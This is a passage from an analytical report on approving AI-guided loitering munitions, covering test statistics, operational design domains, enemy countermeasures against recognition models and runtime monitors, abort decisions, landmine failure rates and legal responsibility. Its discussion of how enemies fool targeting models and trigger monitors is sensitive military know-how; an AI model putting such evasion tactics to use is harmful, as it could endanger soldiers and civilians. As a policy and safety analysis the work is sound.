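Proving a worst-case bound takes many tests because the developer needs a bound for every condition in *C*. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean trials against one countermeasure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. With 20 countermeasures, any of the 20 bounds could be wrong, so to be 95% confident in all of them, the developer can allow each only a 0.25% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. Since ln 0.0025 ≈ −6, the bound for each becomes 6/*n*. A 1% bound then takes 600 clean trials per countermeasure, or 12,000 in total. Testing combinations, such as smoke with decoys, would take more trials.

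Few weapons or human gunners would pass such a test. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that recognition software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. The enemy also has to pay for countermeasures. In the example, the countermeasure lowers the model's chance of recognising a tank by 38 percentage points. If only one protected tank in ten ever meets a munition, each use saves on average at most 3.8% of a tank's value, and a sensible enemy won't spend more than that on it. If the developer cut the error to 10%, the saving would fall to 0.8% and the enemy might not bother.

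The error in a real campaign would therefore lie between the test average and the worst case. Its exact position depends on the enemy's costs, which the approving authority can only estimate.

The 40% also mixes two kinds of mistake. A munition can miss a tank, which may waste the munition, or it can attack something that isn't a tank, which may kill a farmer. The enemy mostly gains from the first kind. Effective camouflage makes the weapon less useful, but does not by itself make it more dangerous to civilians. However, if the developer responds by retraining the model to accept half-hidden and oddly shaped vehicles as tanks, the model may then also accept more tractors, so the new tests have to include both farm traffic and the new camouflage.

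### Countermeasures missing from the tests

The worst-case bound covers only the conditions in *C*, and the developer can list only countermeasures that someone has thought of. Let *W* be the largest error over the tested conditions and *u* the share of engagements in which the enemy uses something untested. With no evidence about the untested part, the overall error could be as high as

(1 − *u*) · *W* + *u*

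If *W* is 2% and *u* is 10%, this comes to 11.8%, of which 10 percentage points come from the untested tenth. The same reasoning applied to the van's trips outside its ODD, but nobody can tell from records how often the enemy will use a trick it hasn't tried yet.

Larger datasets mainly help describe conditions that have already occurred. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of video from the war to train AI for drones. The footage should contain weather, damage and camouflage that no test range could reproduce, but it cannot show a countermeasure that nobody had used when it was recorded. It probably also has too few labeled examples of the best camouflage, because people can't label a vehicle they never noticed.

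Simple countermeasures can work. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues describe an exercise in which US Marines evaded an AI surveillance system by moving oddly and hiding under everyday objects. The training data included no one behaving this way. The paper also describes how new Russian camouflage and decoys confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones in mid-2022. Volunteers retrained the model on new images and restored its performance within days. West and colleagues conclude that training data rarely represents a battlefield well, since it may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading.

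Pentagon researchers Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They base every safety case on a claim that holds only "while operating within its defined scope". They warn that testers may be unable to try all foreseeable conditions and count deliberately deceptive inputs among the hazards.

It may not be possible to define an operational design domain (ODD) for a battlefield the way carmakers define one for driving. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and considered whether the ODD could carry over from driving. They found that developers can specify the weather, road classes and speeds of a driving ODD fairly well in advance. Military command and control, the work of directing forces, takes place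 in a contested setting that is harder to specify.

The paper is about AI agents that choose their own sources and tools and remember earlier tasks. It excludes classical machine learning, so its finding is only indirect evidence about a frozen tank recogniser. Several of its concerns don't apply to the munition, whose model gives the same answer to the same picture and keeps no memory. But the munition does face an adversary, which the paper gives as one reason to doubt that the driving method will transfer.

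Richard and colleagues still think narrow claims are possible if test methods mature. An authority could trust a system for one role under stated assumptions, draw tests systematically from a declared set of conditions, and state the circumstances in which the evidence expires. The ODD in the table is an attempt at such a claim.

### Civilians and surrendering soldiers

Some conditions have no scale on which to set a limit. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull explains that a tank is a military object by nature, but a bridge or phone tower becomes a lawful target only if it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Two identical pictures of a bridge can therefore require different decisions. The law also forbids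 attacks when there is doubt about a target's status, and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify it.

Restricting the munition to tanks avoids the problem of the bridge, but the law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. From 500 m away, a crew standing beside its tank with raised hands may differ by only a few pixels from a crew repairing it. A soldier can surrender in a second, so checking before launch won't help. The developer can write "no surrendering soldiers" in the ODD, but no instrument on the munition can measure whether someone has stopped fighting.

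The difficulty is greater for weapons that target people. Varenikova (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that some Ukrainian AI systems can single out enemy soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that drones tested by Ukrainian forces near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. If confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat. A captured Russian soldier quoted in the CSIS study recalled seeing only drones on the battlefield until the moment of surrender, and a soldier in that position has nobody nearby to surrender to.

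### Settings that leave the enemy fewer choices

An ODD is more convincing where the enemy can't change a condition without giving something up. A missile attacking a ship has to fly towards it, usually at high speed. The attacker can change the missile's route or send decoys with it, but cannot avoid the approach without abandoning the attack. Radar can measure speed and direction without a learned model. The open sea also has less traffic that could be mistaken for a target than a harbour, where ferries and fishing boats would surround the same defences.

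Fixed sites are also easier to specify because analysts can study a bunker for weeks, and the munition only has to match the scene below it with stored pictures. The enemy can cover a bunker but cannot move it. People come and go, however, so an ODD for the site still needs a recent check for civilians.

Ukraine's interceptor drones are a current example of a system with a narrow task, which is attacking Shahed-type drones. These resemble small aircraft and carry an explosive charge over long distances. According to Varenikova, the interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes between November 2025 and June 2026. The AI guides the final approach after the interceptor has locked on. The background is mostly sky, and Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022, so the main look-alikes are friendly aircraft and drones. Mistaking them for targets is still a serious danger, as it was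 in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can also argue that nobody rates any weapon's reliability for all conditions. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. A trained marine who keeps the sand out will get better results than a novice. The article therefore treats reliability as specific to a task, place and user, and an ODD is an attempt to define such conditions.

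Its other example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view. The missile can't distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. Its users should expect that it could strike either, so firing it where both are present is negligent.

This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are unreliable everywhere, but it is weaker evidence that an ODD will remain valid. The article notes that a sandstorm can make a reliable weapon unreliable within an hour. Unlike a sandstorm, an enemy can exploit the weapon's weaknesses deliberately, by adopting disguises that work. The simple missile is also a poor guide to how a neural network will behave. Engineers can predict what the missile will do near a civilian transmitter, but the munition's developer may have to test the model to learn how it handles a new disguise.

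The article suggests that an autonomous system could clear an enemy trench if its users confined it to that trench for a short time, because gunners could shell the same trench without judging each shot separately. The comparison works well when the targets are guns and ammunition stores, but less well when they are people. A trench under attack is likely to contain wounded and surrendering soldiers, and a drone's camera may record a surrender that a distant gunner could not see.

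### What a commander can limit

Trumbull shows how much commanders can do to reduce the danger to civilians from a weapon they know is flawed. His hypothetical drone identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy, but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull suggests launching it at night, when school buses rarely carry children. The operator could also keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park, and use a smaller warhead near civilians.

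Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone would see 20 buses on a school morning and has a 10% chance of mistaking each one for a target. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If it flies at night instead, when 19 of the buses are parked near schools inside the excluded zones, the chance falls to 10%, and the remaining bus is almost certainly empty. These limits on time and place reduce the risk without improving the model or requiring the commander to predict what the enemy will do.

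These limits have to fit the rest of the ODD. The munition in the table needs at least 1,000 lux, so a night launch would be outside its domain until someone had tested it in the dark, probably with a heat-sensing camera. An enemy who learned about the excluded zones could park armoured vehicles beside schools. The munition would then find fewer targets, but it would not attack more buses.

An authority could therefore treat the approval as two claims. The first is that the munition will find and hit tanks, which the enemy has every reason to prevent and can often influence. The second is that it will rarely attack anything else, which depends largely on the area, time and target type that the commander chooses. The enemy has less to gain from making the second claim false, though it could benefit from tricking weapons into killing allies, as Senator Gallego has warned. A tight ODD can give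 the second claim real support when the targets are tanks on empty farmland, but far less when they are infantry in a town, where civilians are close by and the model has to interpret what people are doing.

### How machine vision has performed in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced more combat evidence on machine-vision guidance than any earlier war, but much of it comes from people who make or use the weapons. The March 2025 CSIS study draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that crews often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

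The gain in hit rate depends on the starting point. CSIS describes it as three- to fourfold, although its own ranges imply a gain of 3.5 to 8 times. A Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 gave a hit rate of 30–50% for most units flying by hand, and as little as 10% for new pilots. For a unit that already hit half its targets, a rise to 75% would be only a 1.5-fold gain. CSIS also notes that crews often count a strike as a hit if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

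Most of this gain comes from keeping the drone on course when jamming cuts the link, by which time a person has usually chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) similarly describes Russia's Tyuvik attack drone as able to strike by itself after operators have determined the target. In 2026, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* found that no one had fielded a drone that handles a whole mission, from planning the route to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U had come closest. So there is far less evidence for the task in the table, where the munition has to search for and recognise a tank on its own.

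Recognition range limits that task. According to the 2025 CSIS study, this range has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. From a height of 800 m, a munition with a recognition range of 1 km can recognise vehicles only within 600 m of the point directly below it. The 3 km of visibility required in the ODD does not mean the model can identify a tank at that distance.

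Pilots disagree about how well the guidance works. One from Ukraine's 58th brigade told Reuters (*Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge*, 2025) that a 20 km strike on an apparent Russian tank would have been impossible without it. A pilot from the 110th brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on uneven ground poorly. Both may be right, since a parked tank and a lorry moving over uneven ground are different conditions.

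By 2026 Ukraine was using such guidance on a large scale. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukrainian forces had launched more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel's estimate that the Hornet succeeds more than 80% of the time. A Russian channel has little reason to exaggerate the weapon's success, but an authority couldn't use the estimate without knowing how many launches it covers and what counts as success. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that in May analysts assessed 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles. The launch and strike counts cover different periods and targets, so comparing them does not give a success rate.

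Manufacturers' claims warrant more caution. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module called TFL-1 for small attack drones. The company claims in UNITED24 Media that more than a dozen manufacturers are integrating its technology. A reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched the company's engineers test a drone against an old Lada from 200 m away as the car drove up and down a test road near Kyiv. The test was reasonable for product development but covered only one car on one road.

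Another Ukrainian drone, the Bulava, hit its target in all five launches of a trial in Donetsk, despite camouflage and heavy jamming, according to Euromaidan Press. Five launches are too few for the 3/*n* approximation, so the exact formula is better. Setting (1 − *p*)⁵ to 5%, where *p* is the failure rate, gives *p* = 45%, so a drone that failed 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of hitting its target in all five launches.

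All these figures count hits, and none measures how often a drone attacked the wrong object, which an authority needs to know for the second claim. Good results in Ukraine also wouldn't show that a drone would perform as well elsewhere. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a weapon tested only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics or East Asia, even if its training data included such landscapes. Repeatedly tuning it for one setting can further reduce its performance in others.

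### How quickly an approval goes out of date

Conditions in Ukraine have changed faster than most approval processes could follow. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 soldiers, manufacturers, officials and other experts, and describes innovation cycles that last weeks. In 2023 the radio links of small attack drones mainly used the 868 and 915 MHz bands. Between 2024 and 2025 the links spread across a range from 300–400 MHz up to 1,200 MHz, and jammers could no longer cover the whole range. An approval that assumed the jamming of 2023 would no longer have matched conditions two years later.

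Guidance changed just as fast. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025, complained that drones were easy to jam and could not fly in wind, rain, snow or fog. *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them* (2025), from the newsletter Trench Art, quotes this complaint and argues that AI-guided drones now get through both fog and jamming. The newsletter also dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for small quadcopters and 2026 for mid-range fixed-wing drones. The claim about jamming is more plausible than the one about fog, because onboard guidance can replace a radio link but an ordinary camera still captures little in thick fog.

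Longer testing gives better evidence about the next version of the munition's model, but it keeps the old version in use for longer, which does more harm when conditions change quickly. Suppose, with invented timings, that each new version works for three weeks at the earlier average error of 3.9%. The enemy then adopts the countermeasure widely, and the error stays at 32.4% until the developer has retrained, tested and released the next version. If this takes one week, the average error over the whole cycle is (3 × 3.9% + 32.4%) / 4, or about 11%. If it takes five weeks, the average is about 22%.

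West and colleagues want updates within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. Repeating the 12,000 trials for 20 countermeasures in 48 hours would mean running 250 trials an hour. A developer could do that with recorded or simulated images, but not with real flights. West and colleagues also warn that improvised updates can skip quality checks and leave units with different versions. They cite electronic-warfare aircraft, whose crews receive new libraries of radar signatures in or near the combat zone, as a more orderly precedent.

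An authority could approve the munition's first frozen version together with a procedure for updating it. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests, including farm traffic and every countermeasure seen so far. The approval could lapse after three weeks, or earlier if crews reported something new, following Richard and colleagues' suggestion of expiry conditions. Crews could then keep the remaining munitions on the ground, but a munition already in the air without a radio link would not receive the warning.

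## What should a weapon do once it is outside its domain?

A car that leaves its ODD can usually stop and be fairly safe, but a munition in flight cannot stop. If its motor cuts out over a village, it comes down in or near the village with its warhead. The operator may be unable to take over because jamming has cut the radio link. The developer therefore has to choose before launch what the munition will do after an alarm, and every choice can hurt someone.

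The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a "safe state" in two ways. The main text defines it as a state whose risk is acceptable for what the system is doing and where, so an armed weapon attacking a target counts as safe, "except to the enemy". The glossary defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to anyone. A flying munition can meet the first definition, but can meet the second only after it has landed and its warhead is disarmed.

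### Six things a munition can do

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires the weapon to end the attack or ask the operator, but that requirement does not determine where the munition goes next. The non-binding 2021 guide recommends that designers include an abort function and choose in advance what the munition will do if it loses its link or develops a serious fault.

| Option | What it needs | What can go wrong | Example |
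|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Enough charge, navigation, a clear landing site | An armed munition lands among its own side's people | A drone in the guide that returns after losing its link |
| Loiter | Enough charge, and conditions that may improve | It runs out of charge over the wrong place | The directive's option of asking the operator |
| Self-destruct | Nobody below, a reliable fuze | The blast hurts someone, or the warhead fails to explode | American air-dropped mines |
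| Disarm and come down | A fuze that can be made safe again | It hits someone, or the enemy recovers it | Mines whose batteries run down |
| Fly to a preset point | Navigation, and a point that is still empty | People have moved there since launch | The guide's suggestion of crashing in a safe zone |
| Continue the attack | Good evidence that the target is right | A wrong strike | Early Switchblade 600 munitions after losing their link |

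A munition that must be able to return has less time to search. Suppose the loitering munition can fly for 40 minutes at 100 km/h and its search area is 25 km from the launch site. The flight out takes 15 minutes, which leaves 25 minutes for searching, or only 10 if the munition must keep enough charge to come back. When it returns, the crew has to handle a weapon that may still be armed, so the Department of Defense advises designers to consider who and what is near the recovery site.

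Loitering only postpones the decision. In one of the guide's examples, a steering cable snaps on an uncrewed boat, which enters its preset safe state and circles until it runs out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have helped in that case, but it would not help an aircraft in flight.

Whether a weapon should continue its attack depends on what set off the alarm. According to Tan, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. This can be reasonable if a person chose the target moments before, because losing the link does not make the target any less likely to be a tank. Continuing is much harder to justify after an alarm about the camera images, because the munition needs them to stay on the target. If a weapon detects a fault in its target classification, the guide advises that it alert the operator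 and not select or attack anything by itself.

Each fallback is also safe only under certain conditions. The Cruise robotaxi's pull-over, for example, was safe only if nobody was under the car. A developer can combine several fallbacks to depend less on any one. The munition might turn away from the target, circle for three minutes in case the smoke clears, and then disarm on its way to an abandoned quarry.

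### The decision after an alarm

Suppose the munition's model has classified an object as a tank when the runtime monitor gives an alarm. The operator is out of reach. Let *p* be the probability that the munition is outside its ODD. Let *a* be the chance that the object is not a lawful target if the munition is inside, and *b* the same chance if it is outside. The probability of a wrong strike is then

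*e* = (1 − *p*) · *a* + *p* · *b*

If a right strike is worth *V* and a wrong one costs *L*, the expected value of attacking is

(1 − *e*) · *V* − *e* · *L*

This is positive only if *e* is less than *V* / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose a correct strike is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −20 (both figures are invented). Attacking then has a positive expected value only if *e* is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. The table shows the expected value of attacking for several values of *p* and *b*, with *a* at 1%.

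| Probability of being outside (*p*) | *b* = 10% | *b* = 30% | *b* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.70 | +0.49 | −0.25 |
| 16% | +0.49 | −0.18 | −2.54 |
| 60% | −0.34 | −2.86 | −11.68 |

The middle row assumes that 16% of alarms are true, as in the earlier example of a monitor for rare exits. After an alarm from that monitor, the munition should attack if its error rate outside the ODD is 10% and abort if it is 30%.

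Without tests outside the ODD, a cautious authority has to assume the worst about *b*. Under that assumption (last column), the munition should abort once *p* exceeds about 4%. Developers therefore have a reason to test a weapon in conditions where they never intend to allow its use. If trials in snow showed that *b* was about 10%, the threshold for *p* would rise to 42%, and the munition would abort far less often without any change to its ODD.

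So far, aborting has had a value of 0. If its value is instead −0.3, to account for the lost munition and the danger to people below, the munition should attack whenever the expected value of attacking is above −0.3. The choice in the middle cell, where that expected value is −0.18, then changes from aborting to attacking. A safer fallback would bring the value of aborting closer to 0, so the developer could use a more cautious rule.

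Checking again can be better than making either choice immediately. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of exits and gives false alarms 5% of the time, and the munition circles back for a second check after an alarm. If the two checks are independent, a second alarm raises *p*, the probability that the munition has left its domain, from 16% to about 78%, and no alarm lowers it to about 1%. But two pictures of the same fog from the same camera are hardly independent, so the munition would need a different angle, a different sensor or a gap in the fog.

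If the link still works, the munition can send the picture to a human operator. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares the risk of autonomous weapons with that of weapons that keep a human in the loop, and the comparison is also useful after an alarm. Asking the operator is better only if they make fewer mistakes than the model on the pictures that cause alarms, and a tired operator looking at a blurred shape may not.

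One objection to the calculation is that somebody has to assign a value to a civilian's life. Another is that it gives unacceptable answers for valuable targets. If the benefit of a correct strike equalled the harm of a wrong one, attacking an object with a 49% chance of being a farmer's tractor would have a positive expected value. The law does not allow commanders to trade doubt against value like this. Additional Protocol I also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. When the link is down, the commander cannot learn this, so the developer has to build the duty into the weapon. An authority could require this by setting a fixed upper limit on *e* for every target and using expected value only to make the rule stricter.

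### When the enemy sets off the alarm

Jamming the radio link may be the easiest way for an enemy to cause an abort. The Department of Defense advises that a system return to a safe state if it unexpectedly loses contact for a set time. In Ukraine, where drones often lose their link, a single jammer could then turn back every munition within range. The guide has a narrower rule for choosing targets. A weapon that has lost contact should not pick new targets, and an operator's approval of earlier ones should expire after a time that suits the mission. Under this rule, a jammer could not cancel an attack that a person has just approved, but the munition would also be unable to search for tanks on its own, which is the task its developer wrote the ODD for.

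An enemy can also target the monitor. Suppose 100 munitions each find an object their model classifies as a tank, and 10 of them are outside their ODD. The model's classification is wrong for 1% of the munitions inside the ODD and 30% of those outside. A sensitive monitor stops 95% of the munitions outside the ODD and 5% of those inside, while an insensitive one stops 40% of those outside and 1% of those inside.

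| Monitor | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 85.0 | 1.0 | 65 |
| Insensitive | 92.4 | 2.7 | 39 |
| Sensitive, with the enemy setting it off in 80% of attacks | 17.0 | 0.2 | 13 |

The total again counts a right strike as 1, a wrong one as −20 and an abort as 0. The sensitive monitor has the higher total until the enemy can set it off in about 40% of attacks. Beyond that, the insensitive monitor does, although it allows more wrong strikes. An army under pressure would be tempted to turn the sensitivity down, and civilians would bear much of the added risk.

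Some of these alarms are correct. If smoke hides most of the tank, the model lacks the evidence it needs, and a munition with no monitor might miss the tank or hit something else. The monitor gives the enemy a new advantage only when a trick triggers the monitor without disturbing the model, such as an odd pattern of lights beside a tank in plain view. Testers can look for such tricks by trying as hard to cause aborts as they do to cause wrong strikes.

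A trick also matters less if the enemy has to give something up to use it. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters. A radar crew can remove the drone's target by switching the radar off, but then the crew cannot use it to find aircraft. A tank crew, by contrast, gives up nothing by putting out a patterned sheet.

The most promising reply is to vary the threshold with the target and the place. With *a* at 1% and *b* at 30%, as before, the threshold for *p* depends on the cost of a wrong strike:

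| Setting | Cost of a wrong strike | Abort if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Warships far from shipping lanes | 5 | 54% |
| Tanks on farmland | 20 | 13% |
| Tanks beside a village | 50 | 3% |

The values assigned to the outcomes are invented. An enemy would have to create a very convincing alarm to stop an attack at sea, but almost any alarm would stop one near the village. An enemy might therefore move its tanks into the village. It already has a reason to do so because lawful attackers hold back near civilians, although the law of war forbids using civilians as a shield. The munition also needs its position to select the right threshold. If jamming makes that position uncertain, the munition should use the strictest threshold that could apply.

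Keeping the threshold secret helps for a while, but a frozen monitor reacts to the same trick in the same way, and an enemy can count how many munitions turn back. The army can keep the same count, and if a monitor that normally stops 14 munitions in 100 suddenly stops 80, the developer can examine the last pictures the munitions sent to look for what changed. The trick is also harder to sustain against a munition that can loiter, because the enemy would have to renew a five-minute smoke screen several times to outlast a 20-minute search.

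### What mines show about fallbacks

Armies have for decades used landmines, which work without an operator and cannot detect when conditions have changed. A mine laid to stop tanks is still there when farmers return to the land. Engineers therefore added a timer that detonates the mine after a set period. If the mine fails to self-destruct, it should stop working when its battery runs down, which is called self-deactivation.

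The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets numerical limits for both mechanisms. The limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and to other anti-personnel mines laid outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a backup that fails once in 100 times meets the second limit, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no maximum failure rate.

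American officials have claimed far better performance. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* (January 2020) put the chance of a mine staying active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) compared such claims with what a clearance company found after the 1991 Gulf War. American forces reported using about 118,000 mines set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. At the claimed self-destruct rate of 99.99%, about 12 should have failed, but the company, which cleared one of seven sectors of Kuwait, reported 1,977 failures.

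The Department of Defense (2002) rejected the audit office's findings as inaccurate and speculative. The company's count does have a serious flaw, because it includes 746 anti-tank mines of an artillery-fired type, although American forces reported firing only 432. Even without that type, the count contradicts the claimed failure rate of 0.01%. The company also found 1,046 Gators, which aircraft drop, and the forces reported using 116,770 of these in the whole war, so at least 0.9% failed, ninety times the claimed rate. Poor records of use cannot alone explain the gap, because 1,046 failures at the claimed rate would imply more than 10 million Gators, and the forces took only 2.2 million mines of all types to the region.

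The company may still have misidentified some mines, and a mine that failed to explode may have had a dead battery. The company's staff treated all the mines as dangerous. They told the GAO that some had apparently exploded without any trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

In tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground, none was left live, which by the 3/*n* rule supports a failure rate below about 0.005%. But an Army manual gave 2–5% as the share that fail to self-destruct on time, and an Army study in 2000 found dud rates of over 7% and over 10% for two versions of the artillery-fired anti-tank mine. Fuzes and their batteries have operating conditions too, so the proving-ground result holds only for conditions like those at the proving ground. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) gives a clear example of this limit with rockets that scatter small bombs.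 In one test 23% of the bombs failed, but the testers had cooled the rockets to −25°F (−32°C), and the Army had not repeated the test at temperatures like those of the war.

Age can change a frozen design as well. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* says the American stock dates from 1997 or earlier and calls its failure rates unpredictable and often unknown. These mines may still be in use. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites pictures and media reports suggesting that American forces dropped Gator anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. American policy still relies on a self-destruct timer and a battery that disables the mine when it runs down. A December 2025 memo from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, allowed scattered anti-personnel mines only if they had both.

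ICBL-CMC (2024), a coalition against landmines and cluster munitions, argues that self-destructing mines still endanger civilians and are just as dangerous and costly to clear as other mines. Even if the timer works perfectly, a child can step on a mine in its first hour. Negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty refused an American request to exempt self-destructing mines, and the treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, however long they stay active.

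For the munition, failure rates in the field matter more than the treaty limits. Suppose an army launches 10,000 munitions and the sensitive monitor aborts 14% of them, or 1,400. If each one disarms with 99.99% reliability, there will probably be no live warheads on the ground. If 2–5% fail to disarm, as the Army manual assumes for mines, there will be 28 to 70. An enemy who sets off the monitor in 80% of attacks would raise the number to about 170 to 410, all in the area the fallback was supposed to protect. The authority therefore needs to test the fallback as thoroughly as the model, in the cold, after a hard landing and after years in storage.

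### Who answers for a strike outside the approved conditions?

Suppose the army approved the munition for farmland without snow. A commander launches it over snow-covered farmland anyway, and it kills a farmer on a tractor. In another case, the ground is clear at launch, but snow falls during the flight and the monitor fails to detect it. The harm is the same, but the commander made the mistake only in the first case.

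The state's responsibility is the simplest to establish. Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It therefore remains responsible when a commander ignores the ODD. Amended Protocol II similarly makes each side responsible for all the mines it lays, including those that fail, and requires it to clear or maintain them. But a state cannot be imprisoned. At most it pays compensation, and often it pays none.

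A commander who knowingly launches into snow is the clearest candidate for personal blame, because the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions. Criminal guilt is harder to prove. Amended Protocol II calls for criminal penalties only for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules, and war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. The older doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, fits poorly here because a munition commits no crime. If the snow starts during the flight, the commander may have done nothing wrong.

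Tan describes a case between these two. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search for the individual tanks and strike unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The area where the tanks could be grows quickly with time. A tank moving at 30 km/h can be 10 km away after 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search a circle of about 314 km², along with whatever else is in it. If the approval expired after five minutes, the circle would be only about 20 km².

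The officials who approve a weapon are responsible for different errors, such as accepting too little test evidence or a domain that no commander could check. They would have a good defence for the January launch because they excluded snow from the domain. That defence is weaker if everyone expected the war to last into winter and the army had no other weapon. American car-safety investigators took a similar view of Tesla's warnings to drivers.

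Weapons makers have strong protection from liability, at least in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. A written ODD could help a maker meet the first and third conditions. It would not protect a maker that knew the monitor missed half of all snowfalls and did not tell the government.

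Together, these rules can leave no individual liable for a death. CNAS (2021) has proposed seven principles for using autonomous functions while preserving human judgment and responsibility. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" does not by itself identify who is responsible. The munition's approval could assign responsibility in advance by making the commander answerable for the launch conditions, the approving officials for the limits and the test evidence, and the maker for the accuracy of its disclosures.

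Any such division depends on records, and a munition usually destroys the records it carries. The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, shows the difficulty. Tan recounts that some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the drone had attacked retreating forces in Libya without an operator, which its maker disputes. An army could keep much of the evidence on the ground. For scattered mines, Amended Protocol II already requires a record of the estimated area, the number and type, the date and time, and the self-destruct period. An army could record the same details for each munition it launches, along with the software version, the weather, the age of the last surveillance image and the threshold at which the munition would abort.
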